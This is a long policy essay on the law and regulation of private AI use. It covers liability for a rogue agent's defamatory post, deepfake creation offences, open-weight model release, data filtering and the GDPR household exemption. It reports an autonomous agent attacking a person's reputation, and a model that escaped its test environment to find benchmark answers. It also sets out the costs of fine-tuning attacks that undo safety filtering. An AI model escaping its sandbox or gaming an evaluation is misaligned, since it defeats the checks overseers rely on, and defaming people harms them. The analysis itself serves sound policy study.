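The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, with a narrower rule for people who used AI privately. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Their debate was about AI companies, and new rules for companies might not change private operators' liability.

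### When nobody can be found or nobody can pay

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But a lawsuit needs a defendant, and Shambaugh did not have one when the agent attacked him. He later found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt.

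A court could order the agent's email provider or its code-hosting site, GitHub, to hand over account details. The companies whose models the agent used might also have payment records. Getting these records takes time and money, and the details may be false or lead to someone in another country. If the operator had run a model on their own hardware, there would have been no model company to ask. Registering agents might help victims trace an operator, but careless or malicious people could fail to register.

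The technology news site Ars Technica also wronged Shambaugh by publishing quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. The publication had a reputation to protect, while MJ Rathbun's operator could abandon the agent's name and start again with another.

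A victim who identifies the operator and wins in court may still be unable to recover damages or legal costs, because a defamation case can cost far more than a hobbyist owns. Shambaugh warns that one person could also run a hundred agents and harm thousands of people. Strict liability would make these cases easier to win but would not make the defendant any more able to pay.

EU countries have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up schemes for victims of defective products when nobody liable can pay, but these would not cover a damaged reputation. A general fund for victims of agents would need contributions, and insurers have little experience to base them on. The Casualty Actuarial Society's article about Shambaugh, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, describes the questions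 as "uncharted waters for actuaries", the people who calculate insurance risks.

Many victims of a post like this would want it taken down before they considered damages. GitHub hosted the agent's blog and could have removed the post without knowing who the operator was.

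## When is it a crime to make something with AI and keep it private?

Van de Sloot imagines a man who has kept private photographs of his former girlfriend and uses them to make a sexual deepfake video of her on his computer. He tells his friends about it, and they tell her. On van de Sloot's reading, the GDPR does not cover making or keeping the video. It would apply once the man posted the video online or sent it to a large group of friends, but that would be too late to prevent the harm, because thousands of people can watch a video within hours and any of them can keep a copy. Some legislators have chosen to act before that point, and sexual imagery is now the clearest area in which private creation can itself be a crime.

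### Is there harm before anyone sees it?

Van de Sloot gives two reasons for narrowing the household exemption so that the law covers this man. Making the video may be wrong in itself, and a regulator could deal with it before it spread. But regulators are already short of staff, and he thinks that having them monitor people's homes might be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. He also sets out the argument that a deepfake, like a sexual fantasy or an explicit drawing, does no harm while it stays private.

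The comparison with a fantasy is weak because nobody can steal or forward a fantasy. The comparison with a drawing is better because a drawing can also leak, but people who see a drawing know that somebody made it up, while a realistic video looks like a record of something the woman did. Still, the risk of a leak cannot justify a criminal offence by itself, because many people keep real intimate photographs that a partner gave them willingly, and those could do as much damage if they leaked.

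If a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman and keeps it private, the case for an offence has to rest on what he has already done to her. In van de Sloot's example, she suffers before anyone else has watched the video, because she knows it exists and cannot control who will see it. Some would say that he wrongs her even if she never finds out. Under English law, a man who, for his own sexual gratification, secretly films a woman undressing commits voyeurism whether or not she learns of it. A deepfake, unlike such a film, reveals nothing true about her, but labelling it as fake does little to help her, so exposure of the truth cannot be the main harm.

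### England's creation offence

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence came into force on 6 February 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), some critics had accused the government of delay, and it acted after a controversy over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

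The prosecution has to prove that:

- the defendant intentionally created the image;
- the person it appears to show did not consent to its creation;
- the defendant did not reasonably believe that the person consented.

The image must look like a photograph or film, so Parliament criminalised the realistic video but not van de Sloot's example of an explicit drawing of a former partner.

The man in his example would commit the offence by making the video. Prosecutors would not have to show that he meant to share it or humiliate her. Her past agreement to be photographed would not help him much, because the offence depends on whether she consented to the fake. But someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a friend on a beach and gets a nude has not created the nude intentionally.

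A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples, but the government must review how the defence is working and publish the results within two years of the offence coming into force. Asking another person to make an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. This applies wherever that person is, so the man could not escape the law by paying somebody abroad. Neither offence covers someone who only keeps an image that another person made.

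The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or 51 weeks if a 2003 sentencing change ever takes effect. A court can also take away the image and the device that holds it.

Prosecutors can bring a case for this offence within six months of receiving enough evidence, up to a limit of three years after the offence. The usual limit for minor offences is six months from the offence itself, which would be little use for something that may sit unnoticed on a laptop. If the man made his video in March 2026 and the evidence reached prosecutors in January 2028, they could charge him until July 2028. If it reached them in April 2029, they could not charge him, because more than three years would have passed since the offence.

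### When the software is illegal

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers programs and electronic information, so it could apply to a model's weights on a home computer.

In late July 2026, the official legislation website still marked the section as not in force. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm DWF, lists "image generators" among the provisions now in force. But that entry is about intimate-image abuse, so it may refer to a separate offence for tools that make images of adults.

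According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the child-abuse tool offence was meant to close a gap in the law. It was already illegal to make, possess or distribute child-abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to have a model tuned to produce them. Some of these models reproduce the likeness of real children. The government also says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording supports this, because it covers models made or adapted to produce such images, and ordinary image generators are not. A model tuned on adult pornography that can also produce illegal images would be a harder case. A court would probably look at the training data and at how people described the model to each other.

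The tool offence requires less proof of a guilty mind than the creation offence. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a person who possessed an illegal model knew what it was. The defendant has to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Proving this could be difficult for a hobbyist who has downloaded hundreds of image models and knows little about how their creators trained them.

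The government chose a narrower offence for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the human-rights effects of the draft law, describes a ban that covers making, adapting and supplying these tools but does not mention possession. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person would think the defendant had made or supplied the tool to create such images. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images has a defence. The Home Office issued guidance to police on these offences in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

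According to the memorandum, a man who fine-tunes a model at home to digitally undress women could commit an offence before making any pictures, but someone who downloads the finished model and never uses it would not. The EU's ban on such systems probably does not apply to private users of a finished app.

### South Korea, and laws that wait for publication

South Korea goes further than England. Until 2024, making a sexual deepfake was a crime there only if the maker meant to distribute it. After deepfakes of students and other women spread through groups on the messaging service Telegram, the National Assembly removed that condition and raised the maximum sentence to seven years. It also criminalized possessing, buying, storing or watching such material, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

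Punishing viewers may reduce demand for deepfakes that other people make, which England's creation offence does not do directly. But a viewing offence also covers someone who opens a file in a group chat out of curiosity, which is much less serious than making a deepfake video of a woman he knows.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, applies only when someone publishes an image or threatens to. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or realistically AI-made, of an identifiable person online without consent. If the person is an adult, the publisher must also have intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. The man who keeps his video to himself does not break this law, even after his friends tell the woman about it, but he would if he tried to frighten her by threatening to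 post it.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women takes a similar approach. By June 2027, member states must criminalise creating sexual deepfakes and then making them accessible to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They may also punish private creation, but the directive does not require it.

A publication offence is easier to enforce because the police may not need to search a home for evidence, but the authorities can act only once copies are circulating.

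### The right to possess in the United States

The US Constitution also limits laws against private possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not normally cover obscenity, meaning sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. But the Court held that a state has no business telling someone alone at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch".

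The Court recognised an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which concerned sexual images of real children. It let Ohio punish possession even at home because the state was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market for their abuse, whereas Georgia had wanted to control what a man put into his own mind. The Court also reasoned that the images permanently recorded the abuse.

Neither case involved images of children who did not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on such computer-generated images because it covered material that was not obscene and was made without harming a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers only obscene images but applies whether or not the child is real.

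Prosecutors used that law against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, and with sending some to a minor. They alleged that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image model he had installed on his own laptop, and accepted that the images did not show any real child. In early 2025, a district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

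On 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee wrote that Supreme Court precedent decided the case (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). The full opinion sets out the reasoning in two steps (LAW.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026).

The judges first held that *Stanley* covered Anderegg's possession. The government had argued that the case involved interstate commerce because his laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. But the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. The judges also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because that decision had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

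They then asked whether there was a strong enough reason to override that right, as there had been in *Osborne*. The government gave four, and the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002:

- **Offenders could use the images to groom children.** The Court had held that the government cannot ban speech because it might contribute to a crime at some indefinite time.
- **The images could encourage abuse.** The Court had found the connection too remote, but left room for stronger evidence. The Seventh Circuit judges found that the government had only repeated its old arguments.
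- **A ban would shrink the market for images of real children.** The Court had thought this implausible, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if artificial images sold just as well.
- **Investigators cannot tell artificial images from real ones.** The Court had held that the government cannot suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The last answer has weakened most since 2002, when computer-generated images were much easier to recognise. Justice Thomas warned at the time that better technology might one day justify a narrow ban. The Seventh Circuit judges admitted to "some misgivings" but said that only the Supreme Court could change its precedents.

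In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked for the Supreme Court's guidance and raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset for training image generators. If people who build these generators want more of this material, artificial images could increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

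The ruling left the charge of producing the images in place, although Anderegg had allegedly made them on his own laptop. Someone who makes such an image at home and keeps it may therefore be protected from a possession charge but still be prosecuted for producing it. Receiving such images can also be a crime. In a 2025 case, another federal appeals court rejected a man's argument that he could not be guilty of receiving obscene anime because it showed no real children (*United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reproduced by Counsel Stack). *Stanley* therefore helps a defendant most when prosecutors can prove that he has an image but not how he got it.

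*Anderegg* also offers little guidance on AI-altered pictures of real children. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that most of the other federal AI cases its author had seen involved such pictures. The Supreme Court did not rule on altered pictures in 2002, but noted that they affect the interests of real children.

These decisions also do not settle whether an American legislature could punish a man for making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it at home. He would rely on *Stanley*, and the state would reply that there is a real victim, as there was in *Osborne*. The state's argument would be weaker than Ohio's was in that case, because nobody was abused to make the deepfake and there is no market for it.

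English law has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) describes an offence of possessing certain pornographic images of children, including cartoons, drawings and computer-generated images. Parliament thus accepted the comparison with a drawing for images of adults but not for images of children.

| Law | Making it privately | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
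| England and Wales: fake intimate image of an adult | A crime if it looks like a photograph or film | Not covered by the creation offence |
| England and Wales: AI-made abuse image of a child | A crime | A crime |
| South Korea: sexual deepfake | A crime | A crime |
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| US federal law: obscene image of a fictional child | Charge against Anderegg still stands | Protected under *Anderegg* |

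### How the police find out

The investigation of Anderegg began with a direct message sent from his Instagram account. In October 2023, Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the message to the US clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation. Meta would have had nothing to report if he had never sent anything. Police traced the account and searched his house with a warrant.

In van de Sloot's example, the woman finds out because the man talks. She could now go to the English police before the video spreads, but they might struggle to get into his home, because an ordinary search warrant requires an offence that can be tried in the Crown Court, and only magistrates can try the creation offence. The police are more likely to find the video on a phone they have seized for another reason, such as a stalking complaint. A warrant would be easier to get for the child-abuse tool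 offence, which can be tried in the Crown Court.

The 2026 Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds child sexual abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of known images. This will catch some collectors, but a newly generated image will not be in the database.

The difficulty of detecting private creation partly answers van de Sloot's fear about monitoring homes. Parliament has made private creation a crime without giving anyone a general power to look for it, and the sentence for images of adults is too low for the usual search powers to apply. As a result, many offenders will never be charged. The offence helps victims most when they already know about an image, because they no longer have to wait for somebody to publish it.

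### Could the same approach cover voices and profiles?

The creation offence is workable because it is narrow. A court can look at a picture and decide whether it is intimate and realistic, and there are few good reasons to make such a picture of someone without their consent. The offence also requires intention, which protects people whose software does something they did not ask for.

Voice clones are harder to legislate for. A man who trains a speech model on his former partner's voice notes is doing something intrusive, but a daughter might do the same with recordings of her dead father, and a comedian might clone a politician's voice. A ban on cloning a voice without consent would criminalise all three. A narrower offence could cover sexual recordings in a real person's voice, which the English law does not cover because it applies only to images. The reasons for punishing people who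 make fake sexual videos apply almost as strongly to these recordings.

Making something with AI for a criminal purpose can be an offence even before it is used. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make or possess an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes programs and electronic data. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to trick his grandmother out of her savings can therefore commit a crime before phoning her. Prosecutors would have to prove that the clone was meant for fraud, perhaps from a script or a list of phone numbers on the same computer.

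Covert profiling fits this model worst. A profile of a neighbour may contain only true statements from public pages, and a stalker, a worried parent or a novelist could have the same file. Making it a crime to compile such a profile would also criminalise a woman who checks on a man she is about to meet. Legislators could require an intention to stalk or threaten, but the file alone would rarely prove it. That requirement would also exclude the case of the false inference about the driving licence of the diarist's colleague, because the diarist means him no harm.

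## Can rules on model makers, hosts and hardware replace rules on users?

Legislators could put duties on the companies that supply AI tools instead of regulating what people make with them at home, such as covert profiles and cloned voices. The GDPR's recital on the household exemption takes a similar approach, because suppliers remain subject to the regulation even when their customers are exempt. Companies are easier to find than private users, and regulating them doesn't require searching homes. But the approach works only if someone other than the user still has some control over a model that anyone can download.

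### Deciding whether to release a model

A model's maker has the most control just before it publishes the weights. It can keep them private and sell access instead, as Anthropic does with Claude. It can also test the model before release or release it in stages. The AI Act already requires makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them.

Governments sometimes test models before release too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of tests by the British and American testing institutes on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. It was published on 23 July 2026, before the weights were released. One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. The Decoder reported that K3 was well behind the leading American models. If the results had been alarming, neither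 government could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private.

A test of an open-weight model also has to account for how people will modify it after release. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which it fine-tuned for biology and hacking before publishing the weights. Even the modified model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test is much more informative than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, since users can remove the refusals. But it covers only the methods the testers think of, and models can also behave in ways the testers don't expect. K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

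In a staged release, the maker offers limited access first and watches what happens. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest in November. Moonshot took 12 days with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's Kimi blog, the model was available on Moonshot's own services from the first day, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Twelve days is enough for outsiders to find obvious faults, but probably not to learn much about misuse, because anyone planning a crime has a good reason to wait for the weights, which they can run without being monitored.

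Makers can also attach licence conditions to a model's weights. Moonshot released K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence may restrain companies with legal departments, but it has little effect on anonymous individuals.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A maker that wants to publish a model without a particular dangerous ability can try to stop the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on knowledge related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In one version of the filter, they discarded all the flagged documents. In another, they had a small AI classifier review some of the flagged documents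 and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information when they had access to it, and answered well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. This is a serious weakness for an agent with web search, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information by searching hardly needs the model.

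Moonshot has published the clearest figures for a large commercial model. It removed security-related data from two later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and kept general programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test, which gives the model a short hint, the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program.

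| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The score rose by about 48 points from one model to the next. Without the filtering, it would have risen by about 57, so the filtering removed roughly a sixth of the gain. The filtered model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks.

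The effect was probably so small for two reasons. Finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary programming, a skill Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas a fact about a virus is easier to leave out. The company also started late, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and the removal did not affect what K3 had already learned.

Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can hold it to this commitment, but the permitted level of capability rises whenever a closed model improves, and closed models come with monitoring that a downloaded model lacks. One maker's restraint also achieves little when a criminal can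 choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test.

### How long does filtering last?

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material its maker left out of training. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of work. Safeguards that makers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text, which made filtering more than ten times as durable as the alternatives they tried.

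Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a rented data-centre card and costs around $50. Their own experiments used specialised models that learn from protein sequences and could help design dangerous viruses. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79.

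Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried a stronger method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, to the level of an unfiltered one. That was about 20 times the 0.10 million tokens needed with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, which suggests that the method may work even better on models larger than those they tested.

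By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the attack took only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or around 40 seconds of work at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume for one data-centre card. However, the model remained worse at medical questions after a longer attack. Nobody yet knows how the method would perform on a model hundreds of times larger.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Cost of the attack |
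|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological weapons | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | Medical text, with active suppression | A few cents |

These prices leave out the hardest part for a beginner, which is collecting the right data and knowing how to train a model on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and they still consider filtering safer than safeguards added afterwards. They are probably right about the casual user, who will not collect 300 million tokens of virology. But once one skilled person restores the model and uploads it, everyone else can download it for free, and whether they find it depends on the websites that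 host models.

### What hosting platforms can remove

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face and the image-model site Civitai. These sites can remove a model, ban the person who uploaded it and hide it from searches. The sites matter especially for sexual deepfakes, because hobbyists share small add-on files that teach an image model to reproduce one person's face. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, which people had downloaded about 15 million times. Nearly all the models were of women. Making a model took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

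Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media then found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Removal still helps, since a man looking for a model of a colleague may give up if the first two sites don't have one. But removal doesn't affect copies already on people's computers or those they exchange in private groups.

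Platforms have usually removed such material after a complaint. A CJEU ruling of 2 December 2025 may require some of them to check it before publishing. The case, *Russmedia*, concerned a Romanian classified advertising website. In 2018, an anonymous user posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

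The CJEU held that the company was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the person who posted it. Before publishing, the operator of such a marketplace has to:

- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life;
- check whether the advertiser is the person the data are about;
- refuse the advertisement if not, unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another legal ground.

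It must also take security measures against copying. It cannot escape these duties by relying on the EU rule that protects hosts from liability for content they do not know about.

A model that reproduces a particular woman's face is probably personal data, by the same reasoning the EDPB applied to a model that mimics a voice. If its purpose is to make sexual images of her, a court could well treat it as sensitive data, since the CJEU treated the claims in the advertisement as sensitive even though they were false. A site might then need proof of her consent before offering the file for download. This would give her a company to complain to when the uploader is anonymous.

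How far the ruling extends is uncertain. Russmedia's terms let it copy, change and distribute the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and the CJEU relied on this when it found that the company was a controller. A site that only stores files has a better argument that it isn't a controller. Checking a model is also harder than reading an advertisement, because a file of parameters does not show whom the model depicts. The site would have to rely on the title, the sample images and the uploader's description, and a dishonest uploader could hide whom the model depicts by using a generic title such as "portrait style 4".

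Broader duties place a greater burden on honest users. A site that must check whether an uploader is the person depicted may stop accepting anonymous uploads, including from people with good reasons to hide their names. A large company can pay for identity checks and staff to review files, but a volunteer who runs a small archive of models probably can't.

### Checks on cloud customers and graphics cards

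Once a model's weights are public, a government can still try to control the computing power needed to run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Data centres are the most promising chokepoint, because the largest models need more memory than any home computer has.

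Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such rules are designed to find organisations building powerful new models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its main reporting threshold for developers at 10²⁶ operations. The most computationally intensive attack in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about four million times fewer.

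Running a finished model is also cheap. Ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre cards, with 141 GB of memory each, would barely hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. At the $5 an hour per card that Maiwald and colleagues assume, renting them for five hours would cost $250. A threshold low enough to cover that rental would also cover students, small companies and most AI researchers.

A simple identity check for all customers might still be worth having. It would let the police trace an attack to a paying customer and might deter people who don't want to give their name. Customers could avoid it by renting from a host in a country without such a rule.

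No comparable check exists for a computer at home. A shop sells a gaming card once and has no further contact with the buyer, who may resell it. The card performs much the same arithmetic for a game as for a language model, so a ban on powerful cards would also ban powerful gaming computers. In 2021 Nvidia tried to block one use of its gaming cards by selling versions that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, so that more cards would reach gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one version, and by May 2022 miners had unlocked most of the others.

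A register of cards would show who owned one, but not what they ran on it. Finding that out would require hardware that scans its owner's files and sends reports to somebody. Strict enough rules on suppliers would therefore bring back the home surveillance they were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The case for open weights

Private users have a lot to lose from restrictions on releasing models. A person who asks a model about an illness, a debt or a violent husband may not want any company to have a record of the question, and running the model locally is the surest way to avoid that. A local model also keeps working if a company goes bankrupt, raises its prices or closes the user's account.

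Supporters of open weights also make a political argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest reason for them is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates in calling such models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, but its underlying point is sound. A dissident who relies on a hosted model depends on a company that can read what she writes and that her government may be able to pressure.

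Open weights also make AI cheaper and easier to study. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could test them, and this kind of testing shows whether safeguards work. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open-weight models.

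Filtering also has political critics. *Position* (2026), whose full title refers to alignment researchers unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit", warns that a method for removing dangerous knowledge can remove any knowledge its user dislikes. A government could use O'Brien and colleagues' method to remove knowledge of a massacre as easily as knowledge of a virus. Somebody who filters a public dataset can also influence models whose developers do not know about the change. The best protection is for model makers to publish what they filter, although a detailed list of dangerous documents would also help an attacker.

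Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless opposes a ban. He was responding to reports that some American officials were considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. His *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Nvidia also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

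The practical disagreement is therefore about the few models with dangerous abilities. The case for caution is stronger for these models because a maker can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. Delay harms honest users, and a rival may publish something similar anyway. But the harm to users is small if the maker offers a hosted version in the meantime and publishes its smaller models as usual.

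### Where supplier rules run out

A British or European rule on release would miss many of the models it was aimed at. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to build safer ones so that people have an alternative. European law can fine a foreign company that does business in the EU and require websites to stop offering a model there, but it cannot easily stop someone from downloading the file from a server elsewhere.

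China may impose limits of its own. Webster points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that search for software flaws. An important question is whether these controls would cover a general-purpose model that can do both, since publishing weights for anyone to download looks very much like exporting them.

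Supplier rules also become less effective over time, because small models such as Qwen 3.8 27B are catching up with much larger ones. If that continues, a capability that now requires ten rented GPUs and a cloud account will eventually be available on a laptop somebody already owns. Release rules and cloud checks can delay this, and they have to be judged by how much time they give software companies and health authorities to prepare.

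Supplier rules are weakest against harms that need no special ability. A maker can filter out virology because few customers need it, but no maker could filter out the ability to summarise a diary, write a persuasive email or draw conclusions about a neighbour from public pages, because people want language models for these tasks. The diarist's model would pass every pre-release safety test, no website would have a reason to remove it, and she would never need to rent a server. An AI company could design its agents to ask before sending an email, but she could switch that off or use software that never asks.

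## What could regulators ask of private users themselves?

Someone with an ordinary model can compile a secret profile of a neighbour or run an agent that writes to strangers, so rules on suppliers do little about either. Regulators would have to ask something of the person who runs the model. Their options range from publishing clearer guidance to requiring registration and a test, as the EU already does for many drone operators. Heavier rules could prevent more harm, but they also burden more people who harm nobody, and some would work only if somebody inspected private computers.

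### Explaining the exemption better

The lightest option is to leave the household exemption as it is and explain how it applies to AI. The EDPB could publish examples, as it did for tourists and mountain bikers with cameras. It could confirm, for instance, that the exemption covers people who have a model sort their private email but does not cover an agent's public posts. This requires no legislation and could happen within months.

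The Article 29 Working Party wanted something similar when legislators were drafting the GDPR. It set out its views on the exemption in an annex dated 27 February 2013, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Issues Proposals for Amendments to the Proposed Regulation*. Van de Sloot says the Working Party preferred to keep the exemption and let regulators use the Working Party's five factors to decide case by case whether it applied. He notes that the regulators were proposing to enlarge their own powers.

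Van de Sloot rejects keeping the current wording, which he considers ambiguous and incoherent. Official explanations have sometimes added to the confusion. When a petitioner asked for a broader exemption, the European Commission replied that individuals could be controllers when they process data in connection with their professional or commercial activities, such as a doctor in private practice or a sole trader. By that explanation, Lindqvist should not have been a controller, because her activity was neither professional nor commercial.

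Guidance cannot overrule the CJEU, but few household disputes reach that court, and a regulator would find it hard to fine somebody who had followed an example in its own guidance. Guidance could also settle some everyday doubts. In an opinion on the EU's rules for electronic communications, the Working Party wanted to let individuals use virtual assistants to analyse their messages, including for their own work. The same approach under the GDPR would help a self-employed gardener whose inbox mixes clients with friends. It would not help people who are profiled in secret, and might confirm that they have no data-protection rights against whoever profiled them.

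### Rewriting the exemption

Van de Sloot drafts several replacements for the exemption, each with a different test. The table shows the result of each test for two uses of AI. These results are inferences from his wording.

| Test for exempting an individual | Secret profile compiled from public web pages | Agent's open letter on a public blog |
|---|---|---|
| The processing is unlikely to cause any harm | Probably not exempt | Not exempt |
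| The purpose is personal | Probably exempt | Possibly exempt |
| The processing stays in the individual's private sphere | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
| The data also come from that private sphere | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| The data do not reach a large or unlimited audience | Exempt | Not exempt |
| A weighing of harm, source, audience and type of activity | Unclear | Probably not exempt |

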